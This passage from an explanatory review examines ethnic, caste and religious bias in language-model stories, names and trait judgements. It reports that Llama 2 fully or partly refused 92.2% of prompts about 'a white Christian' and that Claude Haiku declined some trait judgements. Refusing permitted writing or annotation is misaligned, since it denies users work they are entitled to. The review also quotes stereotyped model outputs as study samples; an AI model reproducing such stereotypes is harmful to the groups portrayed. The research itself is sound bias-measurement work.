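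Some rescued characters have no name. The word "Inuit" appears in 13 of the 500,000 stories, and in 12 of them the Inuit character is a sick patient. In one of these 12, an American doctor treats an elder by lantern light in a remote Alaskan village, and the elder never speaks. Characters described as gay or transgender mostly appear as clients in a crisis, often teenagers whose parents have thrown them out.

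For most groups, the researchers don't report what share of the stories follow these plots. The role counts show that Maria usually needs help, but not how often she is also an immigrant.

### The word "American"

All 50 unequal prompts apply the word "American" only to the stronger character, which could produce the foreigner plot by itself. One prompt asks for "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", and another for an American doctor and a patient. A reader might reasonably infer that the other person isn't American, since otherwise there would be little reason to mention it. A model trained on human writing could learn to make the same inference and write about a student from Mexico or Cairo. Shieh and colleagues chose the word because people commonly use it for anyone living in the United States, whatever their background, and they did not run the prompts without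 it.

The prompts for neutral relationships specify "two American" partners, friends or siblings, and Ahmed never appears in those stories. He appears 36 times in the stories about unequal relationships, always as the character who isn't described as American in the prompt. That character also has less power, so the comparison can't separate the effect of nationality from the effect of power.

Jamal's result is harder to explain this way. His name suggests a Black American, not an immigrant, and his story with Sara has no foreign element, yet he too mostly gets the weaker role in all three settings. The wording might therefore account for much of the result for Maria, Juan, Ahmed and Priya, but less of Jamal's. Moving "American" to the struggling student, or deleting it, would be an easy way to test this.

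### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated this study on a large scale with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study in size is *Generating the Modal Worker*, for which van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.5 million profiles of people in 41 US occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. They compared the profiles with US labour statistics for 2023 and found nearly the reverse of the pattern in the 2023 stories. On average, the profiles underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12.

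Part of the White shortfall comes from a difference in counting. The labour statistics can count one worker as both White and Hispanic, while the models gave more than 99% of their profiles a single label, so the four changes add up to −11 points instead of zero. If all of the overlap involves White workers, the real shortfall is still large, but about 20 points rather than 31.

The profiles also tie occupations closely to ethnic groups. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek gave 97% of its profiles the same race or ethnicity, Mistral 86%, GPT-4 79% and Gemini 62%. Gemini's overall variety came close to that of the real workforce, but 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96.0% of its cooks were Hispanic. The Asian share of biologists was 87 percentage points higher in Mistral's profiles than in the real workforce, and the Asian share of librarians was 82 points higher in DeepSeek's. Van der Linden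 and colleagues distinguish a general shift, in which a group gains or loses across all jobs, from exaggeration, in which it gains most where it is already common. Hispanic and Asian workers show both patterns. Black workers are mostly missing from the profiles, except in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's.

Newer models may still favour White characters in stories. The prompt for the profiles required each one to state an ethnicity, whereas in the 2023 stories only the names indicated it, and a model may answer an explicit question about ethnicity differently from how it names a hero. Both studies included a version of GPT-4, which over-represented White characters in the stories but under-represented White workers in the profiles. The versions may differ, but the contrast suggests that the kind of request matters at least as much as the age of the model.

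The evidence on newer models is thinner for names themselves. The "Marcus Chen" result comes from Voss, who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each kind of character 100 times. The model named every software developer Marcus Chen, which exaggerates a real tendency, since about 36% of US software developers are Asian. The plumbers' names varied more but were no less stereotyped. Of the 100 plumbers, 25 had the surname Castellano, 18 were called Kowalski, and none were called Chen. When Voss asked only for "the protagonist", 19 of the 100 characters had the surname Chen, with first names including Mara and Alexandra.

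One person ran this test on one model with one prompt wording, and the requests don't mention the United States. It still shows a problem with repeating the 2023 method, which relied on first names. For Marcus Chen, that method would use "Marcus" and leave out "Chen", which signals an Asian background.

Invented-sounding first names are a further obstacle to measuring characters' ethnicity. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 mostly small models, among them GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, write stories around sets of five pictograms. A model typically gave its most frequent name to more than a fifth of its characters, about the same share as Sarah and John together in 2023. But the most frequent names were now ones like Elara, and none of those in the English stories was among the 100 most common in US birth records. Only 52% of the characters in the English stories had a first name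 that appears in those records. The study did not measure ethnicity, and it's not obvious how it could have with names like these.

Newer models can still use racially stereotyped names when the prompt suggests a racial group. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested this with 15 pairs of matched sentences, each pair with one in standard American English and one in African American English. When asked about the speakers, Claude Haiku chose names such as Jamal, Deshawn and Tyrone for speakers of African American English, and names such as Alex, Casey and Sarah for speakers of standard American English.

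These results make it doubtful that Sarah and John still dominate, and suggest that fixed pairings of occupation and ethnicity have at least partly replaced them. Such pairings may be just as stereotyped as a cast of Johns, even though they can look like progress in a count of names, since a Chen in every software company raises the Asian share.

None of the newer work shows whether minority characters still get the weaker role, because measuring a subordination ratio requires two characters of unequal standing. The profiles and Voss's requests involve one person at a time, as do the story prompts in *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), which specify a single protagonist with a given job. The 2023 prompts are public, and running them on current models, with "American" moved or removed, would show whether the models now make Marcus Chen the star student and which characters they have him tutor.

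## Default identities outside the United States

White people are both the largest and the most powerful ethnic group in the United States, so American stories can't show whether models favour the largest group or the most powerful one. India is a better test because the dominant group there is not always the majority. Hindus are both the dominant religious group and the majority, at about 80% of the population, but the dominant higher castes make up only about a third.

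### Caste in India

Caste is a hereditary social ranking, traditionally tied to occupation. It began in Hinduism but also exists among Indians of other religions. India has more than 3,000 castes and subcastes, which the government sorts into four legal categories for its affirmative action programmes:

| Legal category | Who belongs to it | Share of population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled Castes | Dalits, whom others once called "untouchables", and some other low-ranking communities | 25% |
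| Scheduled Tribes | Tribal communities outside the caste system | 9% |
| Other Backward Classes | Castes in the middle that remain disadvantaged | 35% |
| General Castes | Everyone else, including Brahmins | the remaining 31% |

These shares come from *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025). Elsewhere, the paper gives a combined share of 64% for the first three categories, which would leave 36% for General Castes.

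The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in the Indian states of Uttar Pradesh (north), Tamil Nadu (south), Odisha (east) and Rajasthan (west). They chose these events because their ceremonies are closely tied to religion and caste. Half the prompts asked only for a 500-word story about the event in a given state, and the researchers used these stories to study religion. The other half also asked the model to mention "the caste of the main participants, if and where relevant". In each half, a third of the prompts were plain requests that included no earlier stories, and the rest showed the model its previous stories and asked for another or a different one. The researchers ran every combination 100 times, so each default result below is based on 100 stories.

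General Castes were heavily over-represented in the stories from plain prompts. Across the four states, their share of birth stories exceeded their share of the population by between 34 percentage points, in Odisha, and 54, in Uttar Pradesh. In death stories, the gap ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Because no group can make up more than 100% of the stories, the 57-point gap means that General Castes are a minority in Uttar Pradesh, at most 43% of the population.

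The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. India's 2011 census counted Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes but not Other Backward Classes, which makes the baseline for General Castes less certain. With 100 stories, chance could also move a share by up to about 10 points in either direction. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap of more than 50 points.

The data are weaker for tribal communities, which make up only about 1% of the population in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. Even a model that represented them proportionally would write no tribal stories in more than a third of 100-story samples (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Odisha's tribal population is larger (22%), but GPT-4 Turbo also made up caste names most often for that state. The researchers could not trace 18.2% of the caste names for Odisha, compared with 2.4% for Uttar Pradesh.

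The favoured caste also changed from state to state. The caste terms that distinguished the plain-prompt death stories were "Brahmin" in Uttar Pradesh, "Rajput" in Rajasthan, "Khandayat" in Odisha, and "Chettiar" and "Vellalar" in Tamil Nadu. Seth and colleagues classify all these as General Castes in those states. Words such as "respected" and "revered" were also more common in these stories than in those written after a request for another or a different story. GPT-4 Turbo therefore seems to have had a local default for each state, usually a high-ranking caste.

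This result differs from that of van der Linden and colleagues, who collected American job profiles in which models had to state each worker's ethnicity. Those models under-represented White workers, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had to state caste and still favoured the dominant group. Developers may have worked harder to correct racial skews familiar in the United States than caste skews, but neither study tested that explanation.

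Weddings complicate the picture. The plain prompts mostly produced General Caste couples and words such as "regal" and "opulent". But marriages between caste categories were more common in the stories than in real life in all four states, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that the model may choose the bride's caste and the groom's caste independently. If category i has share p_i, independent choices produce mixed couples at this rate:

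mixed marriages = sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)

If each partner's caste were drawn independently from hypothetical shares of 30% General Castes, 50% Other Backward Classes and 20% Scheduled Castes, 62% of couples would be mixed. The true rate is far lower because real couples mostly marry within their caste. Even a model that strongly favoured General Castes, with shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, would produce 34% mixed couples this way. Seth and colleagues used population shares in this calculation and got rates close to those in the stories. Using the caste shares in the model's own output would have been a stricter test.

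### Religion, and coding without names

In the stories from plain prompts, Hindus were overrepresented relative to their population share in every state and for every ritual. Muslims, who make up 14% of India's population, were nearly absent. Seth and colleagues call this pattern "winner-take-all" because one group's lead turns into almost complete dominance. Hindus are both the majority and the dominant group, so only the caste results separate the effect of a group's power from the effect of its size.

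The researchers coded all the stories by hand, using rituals and stated castes instead of names. A story counted as Hindu if it contained, for example, a Hindu ceremony or Vedic chants, and as Muslim if it contained an Islamic ceremony or a mosque. They looked up each stated caste in government lists.

In one birth story from Uttar Pradesh, the parents are Mohan and Malti, and the baby is Ravi. A count based on names would probably classify the family as Hindu, but the researchers coded the story as uncertain because its ceremony didn't clearly belong to any religion. They generally excluded such stories, about 8% of the total. If many of the others were like Ravi's, the study slightly understates the Hindu share.

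This method records the caste that the model states in the story, where every reader can see it, so it avoids the errors that name likelihoods introduce. Because it misses any caste the model doesn't state, the prompts had to ask for one. It can't show whether ordinary Indian stories, which don't mention caste, are full of upper-caste surnames. The study also used only English prompts and a single model, which OpenAI has since replaced.

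Counting surnames could fill that gap in some states but not others. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports 97.3% accuracy for people from Scheduled Castes in Bihar, where surnames such as Paswan and Dusadh are well-known markers of those castes. But in Rajasthan, one of the four states in the story study, the names of village council heads have no consistent caste markers. *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names* (2022), which draws on electoral rolls and examination records, also stresses that names differ widely between states. A researcher would therefore need separate name likelihoods for each state, for the same reason that Florida's voters are an imperfect guide to the whole United States.

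Newer chatbots do respond to caste markers in surnames. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes a test in which Google's Gemini, when prompted about a successful entrepreneur named Sunita Kamble, portrayed her as a Dalit woman.

### South Africa

White people make up about 7% of South Africa's population but remain much wealthier on average than the Black majority. If the default identities in models' stories reflect a group's power more than its size, white characters should be clearly overrepresented in stories set in South Africa, but there is little evidence so far.

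For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot each complete two story openings for each of 12 names, producing 96 stories. They consider one of the names, Jo-Anne Mitchell, racially ambiguous. Her stories were set in warm, secure homes and resembled those for white-sounding names more than those for Black African names. McKenna and Tshuma tentatively conclude that the models treat a name without a clear racial signal as white.

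Another explanation is that Mitchell isn't ambiguous. Many readers would take it for a white woman's name, and the models may have made the same inference. Each chatbot also wrote only one story for each combination of name and opening. And because the researchers supplied every name, the test can't show which names the models would have chosen for South Africans.

One result hints at a different default, an American setting. When Sioux McKenna gave ChatGPT her full name without any context, it placed the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When she repeated the prompt while logged in to her account, the character became a South African researcher in Makhanda, where McKenna works.

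### An American default in Swedish

A default identity can also come from another country. Devinney and colleagues compared English texts from Meta's Llama 2 with Swedish texts from GPT-SW3, which the research organisation AI Sweden trained mainly on Nordic languages and English. They wrote 51 templates, such as a story about a person going shopping. In some prompts the person was "someone" or "a person", and in others they specified an identity, such as "a Muslim woman". They used software to find the texts most typical of feminine, masculine and nonbinary topics and read 75 of these closely in each language.

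When a prompt didn't specify an identity, both models tended to use the dominant one. Characters were usually straight and cisgender (not transgender), and probably white and Christian. Gender was an exception in English, because Llama 2 wrote about women more often than men. Every wedding in the closely read English texts had a bride and a groom, and the bride typically wore white.

The claims about race and religion rest mostly on interpretation. Devinney and colleagues don't report what share of characters were white or Christian, and their software found no distinct topics for either. Close reading can identify details that are treated as normal, such as the white dress, but it can't measure how often this happens across thousands of texts.

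The characters' names are firmer evidence of an American default. "Sarah" and "John" were by far the most common names in both models' texts, and the same two names made up about a quarter of the named characters in the American stories from 2023. Swedes also use Sara and John, so the names alone don't prove that GPT-SW3 had this default, but other details also suggest it. In a separate set of Swedish texts about characters of specified races, white people played baseball and pickleball while Black people played basketball. In 64% of the texts about violence involving a white main character, the other person was described as Black. Devinney and colleagues consider this an American point of view and suggest that the large amount of English in the training data may explain it.

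Llama 2 could write about people it presented as white and Christian when the prompt did not ask for them in those words, but it fully or partly refused 92.2% of prompts about "a white Christian", the highest rate for any description. The rate was 9.8% for "a man", 55.4% across all prompts that specified an identity, and 3.9% for prompts about "someone" or "a person". Devinney and colleagues suggest that dominant groups so often go unlabelled that naming them draws extra attention to identity, a subject the model's safety training had discouraged.

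### Names in four languages

The names that recent models favor often differ from the most common names in each country. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared names in model-written stories in English, Spanish, French and German with official name registers. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most frequent names in the stories was among the five most common in the register. In French, Leo ranked first in both, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births.

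Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in all four languages, but the names otherwise differed a lot by language. On average, two languages shared about nine of their 50 most frequent names (an overlap of 0.094, calculated as the number of names on both lists divided by the number on either).

These results suggest that some of the names are local and others come from an international stock not tied to any one country, but they don't show which ethnic groups the characters belong to. In Germany, for example, a study of ethnicity would need to check whether Turkish names appear and which characters have them.

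### Invented academic authors

The names of academic authors are a partial counterexample to the idea of a Western default. The authors that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented for Zhong and colleagues had nearly the same ethnic mix as real ones, counting every appearance of a surname. Counting each distinct surname once, the models over-represented Western surnames, but also Korean and Japanese ones:

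| Surname group | Share of distinct invented surnames relative to real ones |
| --- | --- |
| English/Western | 1.5–1.6 |
| Korean | 1.4–1.8 |
| Japanese | 1.4–1.6 |
| French | 0.73–0.75 |
| Russian | 0.60–0.67 |

The ratios reflect how many different surnames the models use for each group. GPT-4o gave its invented authors 4.3% of the 110,279 English or Western surnames in the dataset, but 1.6% of the 64,251 Russian ones. A general preference for Western names would not raise the Korean share and lower the French one. DeepSeek-R1, though made by a Chinese company, followed the same broad pattern as the two American models.

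The task probably explains much of the difference from the stories. The task here was to recall real people, and a paper's title gives clues to its field and sometimes its country. A request for a story about "a person" contains no such clues, so the model's default has more influence. The comparison group includes only people who wrote papers in English, so a close match with it doesn't mean that the names reflect researchers worldwide, let alone the general population.

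### Countries without measurements

No published study appears to count, by ethnic group, the names that models generate for Brazilian or Nigerian characters, and there may be none for Malaysian characters either. Brazil would be difficult to study this way because Brazilians of all races commonly have Portuguese surnames. Nigeria would be a better test because names there often identify a person as Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo, and none of these groups is a majority. However, Nigeria's last census, in 2006, did not ask about ethnicity, so there are no official figures for the size of each group to compare with.

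When researchers use a language model to classify names in countries that have no suitable name lists, the model can also favor certain identities by default. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* found that the ethnicities inferred for people in Uganda systematically overstated the three largest groups. In India, a smaller open-source model correctly identified only 29.8% of the people from Scheduled Tribes. A researcher using such a classifier could undercount minority characters even in stories that represented every group in proportion.

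## How a name in the prompt changes the text

Models chose the names in most of the stories discussed so far, but in everyday use people often supply them. For example, a teacher might ask for a story about Fatima, a recruiter might paste in an application from Darnell, or a user might sign a message with her own name. Researchers can also supply names, which allows a more controlled experiment than counting the names that models produce.

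### The name-swap test

A researcher writes one request, fills in different names and compares the outputs. Nothing else in the prompt changes, so any consistent difference must come from the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment used the same method to test employers.

Models sample their words at random, so two outputs can also differ by chance. A researcher therefore needs many runs to show that texts about John differ more from texts about Jamal than from each other.

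The test measures the effect of a name, which isn't the same as the effect of ethnicity. Names also suggest age and social class, and some are much rarer than others. If a model describes Mable as less ambitious than Madison, the reason may be that Mable is associated with older women. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching names for age and rarity, and by using many names per group so that the result doesn't depend on any single name.

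Matching names for class is more debatable. Suppose a model treats a name as a sign of poverty because it associates Black people with poverty. Comparing only names that suggest the same income would then remove part of the stereotype the researcher wants to measure.

### Nineteen models and 39 traits

Between January and March 2026, Törnberg ran a very large name-swap test of annotation, in which a model labels existing text instead of writing its own. The test covered 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It used 200 names, split evenly among Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White names.

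Törnberg inserted the names into 211 short biographical texts. In one, the person gives a name and adds, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The paper gives the texts' length as 80 to 200 words, which doesn't fit this example. The models then answered yes or no to whether a statement about the person was more likely true than not. The 39 statements covered traits such as intelligence, warmth and leadership, and also laziness, drug use and time in prison. Texts this bland contain little evidence about any of these, so the name may matter more than it would in a full job application.

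For each trait, the gap is the share of yes answers for a minority group's names minus the share for White names in the same texts. The table gives some of the larger gaps, in percentage points, averaged across all 19 models.

| Names | More often judged to be | Less often judged to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arab | hireable (+7.6), intelligent (+3.8), ambitious (+2.4), emotional (+1.9) | compliant (−3.0), self-disciplined (−2.6), warm (−2.4), angry (−2.4) |
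| Asian | intelligent (+4.3), hireable (+3.0), creative (+2.6) | sociable (−4.0), confident (−3.6), a leader (−3.2), self-disciplined (−3.1) |
| Black | hireable (+3.1), gossipy (+1.9), sociable (+1.7), aggressive (+1.2) | self-disciplined (−6.0), warm (−2.3), an educated speaker (−2.0), ambitious (−1.9) |
| Hispanic | intelligent (+3.6), analytical (+3.5), assertive (+3.1), poor (+2.2) | a good communicator (−2.8), self-disciplined (−2.8), trained in science or technology (−2.7), a leader (−2.3) |

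Most of these gaps are small, and few are statistically significant in any single model. Of the 2,964 combinations of model, trait and group, 116 were significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is partly because the data are limited. The roughly four million answers provide about 750 pairs of texts per combination for most models. If changing the name changed the answer in a tenth of the pairs, chance alone could move the gap by about 2.3 points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.1 / 750) ≈ 0.023), so a real gap of two points would usually go undetected.

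Törnberg relies heavily on agreement between models. For example, 18 of the 19 models more often classified people with Black names as aggressive, although the gap was significant in only one of them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the models come from OpenAI and all 19 received the same names. Any quirk in the name lists would skew every model's results in the same direction.

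The lists have quirks. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest someone born many decades ago. The White women's names include Karen, which has its own stereotype, and the Arab names include Rajesh, Arlene and Alain.

The name lists may partly explain the gap in self-discipline. The gap appears for all four minority groups, even Asian people, whom stereotypes usually portray as disciplined. All four groups are compared with the same 40 White names, so if models associate familiar names like John and Susan with steadiness, every other group would look less disciplined. Adding a set of rare White names would test this.

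The whole profile for Asian names is harder to explain that way. The models judged people with these names to be clever but lacking in confidence, sociability and leadership, which matches the "bamboo ceiling", the barriers that keep Asian Americans out of senior jobs. But not every result fits a stereotype. Eighteen models were less likely to judge people with Arab names to be angry.

The models also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Two models judged people with Asian names to be leaders an average of 12.1 points less often, compared with 3.2 points across all 19. Three models rated people with Arab names as significantly more creative, while the 19 models split almost evenly between rating them more creative and less creative. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers only 69.6% of the time, and the paper attributes some of the missing answers to refusals to judge negative traits.

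### Hiring, names and dialect

Every model judged people with Arab and Black names more hireable than people with White names, the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found with human employers. Hispanic names had no consistent effect. Törnberg suggests that developers trained models to avoid the best-known form of name discrimination and overcorrected. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same models before and after post-training.

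A second experiment used dialect to signal ethnicity. Törnberg gave the same models 15 introductions and 20 messages in two versions, one in standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The content was identical. The dialect versions made models judge the writer:

- less professional in tone, by 77.4 points
- less hireable, by 30.5 points
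- less intelligent, by 17.9 points

"Professional tone" arguably just means standard English to most employers, but that argument doesn't apply to judgements about intelligence or prison. Llama 4 Maverick classified the writer as probably having been in prison in 22% of cases for the dialect versions and never for the standard ones.

The sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable, because dialect appears throughout a text and a name is a single word. But dialect and names had opposite effects on hiring, so a model can pass a test based on Black names and still penalise people for writing in a Black dialect.

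### GlobalBias and the character profiles

An older study covers many more ethnic groups and includes text that models wrote themselves. *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) introduced GlobalBias, a set of 876,000 sentences. Each sentence combines one of 400 first names with one of 730 descriptions, such as "good at math", in one of three templates. The names cover 20 ethnicities, with ten male and ten female names for each. African American is not one of the 20.

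The researchers first measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a model finds a sentence. For a sentence of m tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × sum of log P(each token, given the tokens before it))

If a model gave every token in a sentence a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. A lower perplexity means the model was more likely to produce the sentence.

Rare names make raw perplexity scores misleading because they raise the perplexity of any sentence they appear in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sentences about Jenny have an average perplexity of 60 and sentences about Jingzhen 120, for an overall average of 90. The sentence that calls Jenny good at maths scores 56, and the same sentence about Jingzhen scores 80. Jenny's lower raw score links maths with her. Scaling both names to the overall average gives 56 × 90/60 = 84 for Jenny and 80 × 90/120 =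 60 for Jingzhen, so the link is actually with Jingzhen.

Siddique and colleagues make an adjustment of this kind. Their printed formula has the ratio upside down, which would make the problem worse, but this is probably a misprint because the adjusted scores matched human-reported stereotypes better. With Meta's Llama 3, the method matched 50.0% of 44 stereotypes to the right one of four ethnic groups, up from 31.8% before the adjustment and compared with 25% expected from guessing.

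In the full set, 147 of the 730 descriptions (20%) were significantly linked to a group in the smaller version of Llama 3. That number is weak evidence by itself because the researchers tested 40 groups per description at the 1% level. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, about a third of descriptions would show a link by chance (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33). The content of the links is more convincing because many match familiar stereotypes. Arab men's names were linked to "terrorist" and "extremist", Hispanic men's to "macho", and Japanese women's to "shy", "cute" and "always cleaning".

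The researchers then had four models write character profiles for the 400 names, three times each. The prompt included an instruction to avoid stereotypes and clichés. Claude 3 Opus still described Kazuyo as a calm, petite librarian who practises Shinto and enjoys origami, tea ceremonies and bonsai gardening.

To measure how much the profiles depended on the name, Siddique and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess a character's group from the rest of the profile:

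| Model | Correct group out of 40 | Correct ethnicity out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 18.3% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.7% | 32.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 26.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Guessing | 2.5% | 5% |

Religion was the most useful clue to ethnicity in all four models. However, the classifier doesn't distinguish stereotypes from accurate details. Most Japanese people have black hair, but a model that gave Japanese characters black hair would score as more stereotyped than one that assigned hair colours at random. The researchers also picked names that an OpenAI embedding model grouped by ethnicity and gender, so a typical list might reveal less.

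The paper concludes that larger models write more stereotyped profiles. Four models from three companies are weak evidence for that, especially since the companies haven't published most of the models' sizes.

### Biographies for Jewish names

*From Myth to Model*, a 2026 paper in *American Psychologist* by the psychologists Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead, tests how a name changes the text a model writes, whereas annotation tests show how a name changes a model's judgement of a fixed text. GPT-4 Turbo wrote biographies for people with Jewish and non-Jewish names. The researchers then removed the names and all references to religion, so that people rating the characters could react only to the remaining text.

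Jeffay (2026) reports in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* that the model first proposed 126 names for each group, such as Ethan Katz and Tyler Johnson, for Americans aged 18 to 80. One man and one woman for each year of age gives 126, which suggests that the researchers balanced the two lists by age and sex. This would remove one of the usual objections to name-swap tests. Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) describes the names as all male, but that doesn't fit the arithmetic.

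For each name, the model generated a home, a job, values, and three positive and three negative traits, then wrote a text of about 100 words. It described Zachary Oppenheimer, 52, as an ambitious financial analyst who struggles with the personal sacrifices his success required. It described Curtis Stewart, also 52, as someone who "brings history to life" and supports the people around him, but is stubborn and cynical.

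GPT-4 Turbo, a DeepSeek model and 378 people then rated the characters, according to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*. They rated the characters created for Jewish names as more competent, privileged, dominant, self-controlled and obsessive, and as less likable and less community-minded. The human raters saw the same pattern as the models, so it isn't just an effect of how models rate text. The researchers also replicated the findings with DeepSeek and Mistral models.

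Part of the effect may come from the prompt. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model was prompted to imagine being a novelist skilled at choosing names to suit characters' traits. That instruction encourages the model to use whatever the name suggests. The study is therefore good evidence that the model has these associations, but weaker evidence that they would appear in an ordinary request for a biography.

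The researchers also asked models which fictional characters fit the two profiles. The models gave Sherlock Holmes, Walter White and Michael Corleone for the Jewish profile, and Charlie Brown, Marge Simpson and Ron Weasley for the non-Jewish one. Gutman and Gilead connect the first list to the antisemitic image of the Jew as a hidden manipulator.

This step seems less persuasive than the ratings. Any profile that combines high ability with low warmth will match many antiheroes, whichever group it came from, and Törnberg found a similar combination for Asian names. When the researchers asked which social groups people associate with the characters' traits, all three models named Jews, but the researchers had already told the models that the study was about prejudice.

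### The user's own name

A chatbot may have its user's name because the user asked for help with an email or because the chatbot saved the name from an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) calls equal treatment of such users "first-person fairness". Third-person fairness concerns people whom others use a model to judge, such as job applicants.

OpenAI's researchers studied how ChatGPT responds to the same request from users with different names, using millions of real requests. To protect users' privacy, they had GPT-4o compare the replies and judge whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype, instead of reading the chats themselves.

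The accuracy of the answers did not depend on the name. GPT-4o flagged harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. OpenAI also reports that less than 1% of the differences caused by names were harmful, a percentage that leaves out cases where the name made no difference. If this figure and the overall 0.1% describe the same data, names changed the reply in more than a tenth of cases (0.1% / 1% = 10%), and GPT-4o classified nearly all of those changes as harmless.

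The figures for ethnicity are less reliable than those for gender. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial and ethnic ones. GPT-4o also flagged fewer harmful racial stereotypes than gender ones. ChatGPT may produce fewer, or GPT-4o may be missing some.

Models produced harmful stereotypes more often when asked to "Write a story" than in response to any other request tested. An average over all requests therefore understates the rate for stories, which give models the most freedom.

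A low rate of harmful replies also doesn't rule out gaps like those in the annotation study. If a model wrote slightly simpler explanations for users with Hispanic names, a rater comparing two replies might see nothing wrong with either. OpenAI did find occasional differences in tone, detail and complexity of language.

OpenAI made the test part of its standard evaluations, and its safety report on GPT-5.6 still includes a first-person fairness evaluation. No outside group appears to have repeated the original study at a similar scale. Outsiders can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, but they could run the test on public collections of chats, and OpenAI published the instructions with which it gave ChatGPT a user's name.

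A chatbot could also react to cues other than names. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines what a conversation's topic suggests about the user. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the choice of cue can change a study's conclusion, much as hireability rose with Black names and fell with Black dialect. A low score on a name test therefore can't establish that a chatbot treats ethnic groups equally.

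### When adapting to a name is useful

Some adaptation is harmless or welcome. In OpenAI's study, users with female-sounding names more often got stories with female protagonists. A girl who asks for a bedtime story may like that, but another user may find it presumptuous. A fictional character called Kazuyo may need a believable background, and some people with that name do enjoy origami, but it becomes a problem when a model gives that hobby to nearly every Kazuyo it writes about.

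The case for adapting is much weaker for judgements about people. Being called Susan rather than Shameka doesn't make someone who likes quiet evenings more or less self-disciplined. An employer who wants to know about an applicant's self-discipline should look for evidence in the application.

Advice is the hardest case. Pawar, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2025) use the phrase "presumed cultural identity" in the title of their paper on how names shape models' responses. Suppose a user named Maria asks for dinner ideas and the model suggests only Mexican dishes. If half of the Latine Marias in the Florida voter data wanted Latin American food that evening (an invented figure), Latin American suggestions would suit about 36% of all Marias there, plus any non-Latine Marias who wanted the same. Only Mexican dishes would suit even fewer, since many Latino Floridians have roots in Cuba or Puerto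 Rico.

A model that ignores the name may default to a majority identity instead of being neutral. A user named Fatima who asks how to decorate for "the holidays" might get a plan for Christmas. A model can often avoid both this default and ethnic stereotypes by using other information it has about the person, as ChatGPT did when Sioux McKenna was logged in to her account. If the conversation contains nothing relevant, the model can offer Maria a varied menu or prompt Fatima to say which holidays she means.

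## How marginalised groups are described

A prompt can also state a person's identity outright. Designers ask language models to invent typical customers, researchers have models answer surveys as "a Hispanic woman", and some users of companion chatbots choose the chatbot's race. In these cases the prompt determines which group appears, so only the model's description of that group remains to be measured.

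### Finding the words that set a group apart

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write short portraits for *Marked Personas*, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They combined five ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary) to get 15 groups. Each model wrote 90 portraits per group, 15 for each of six prompt wordings, for a total of 2,700 across both models.

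The researchers treated White people and men as the defaults, then looked for words that were significantly more common in portraits of everyone else. A word counted as distinctive of Black women only if it distinguished their portraits from those of White people and also from those of men. The method doesn't require a list of known stereotypes, so it can detect unfamiliar ones, but the researcher has to decide in advance which group is the default.

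The statistic behind it is the weighted log-odds ratio, which Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, developed to compare the language of political opponents. Suppose a word appears c₁ times among the N₁ words about one group and c₂ times among the N₂ words about the other. It also appears p times in a background collection of P words. Let a₁ = c₁ + p, a₂ = c₂ + p, T₁ = N₁ + P and T₂ = N₂ + P. Then:

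z = [ln(a₁ / (T₁ − a₁)) − ln(a₂ / (T₂ − a₂))] / √(1/a₁ + 1/a₂)

The numerator compares the word's odds in the two sets of portraits. Adding the background counts pulls both odds towards ordinary usage, which mostly affects rare words. The denominator is an estimate of how much the difference would vary by chance. A word counts as distinctive if z is above 1.96.

In this invented example, each group's portraits contain 10,000 words and the background contains 30,000:

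| Word (invented figures) | Black portraits | White portraits | Background | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 600 | 560 | 1,740 | 0.62 |
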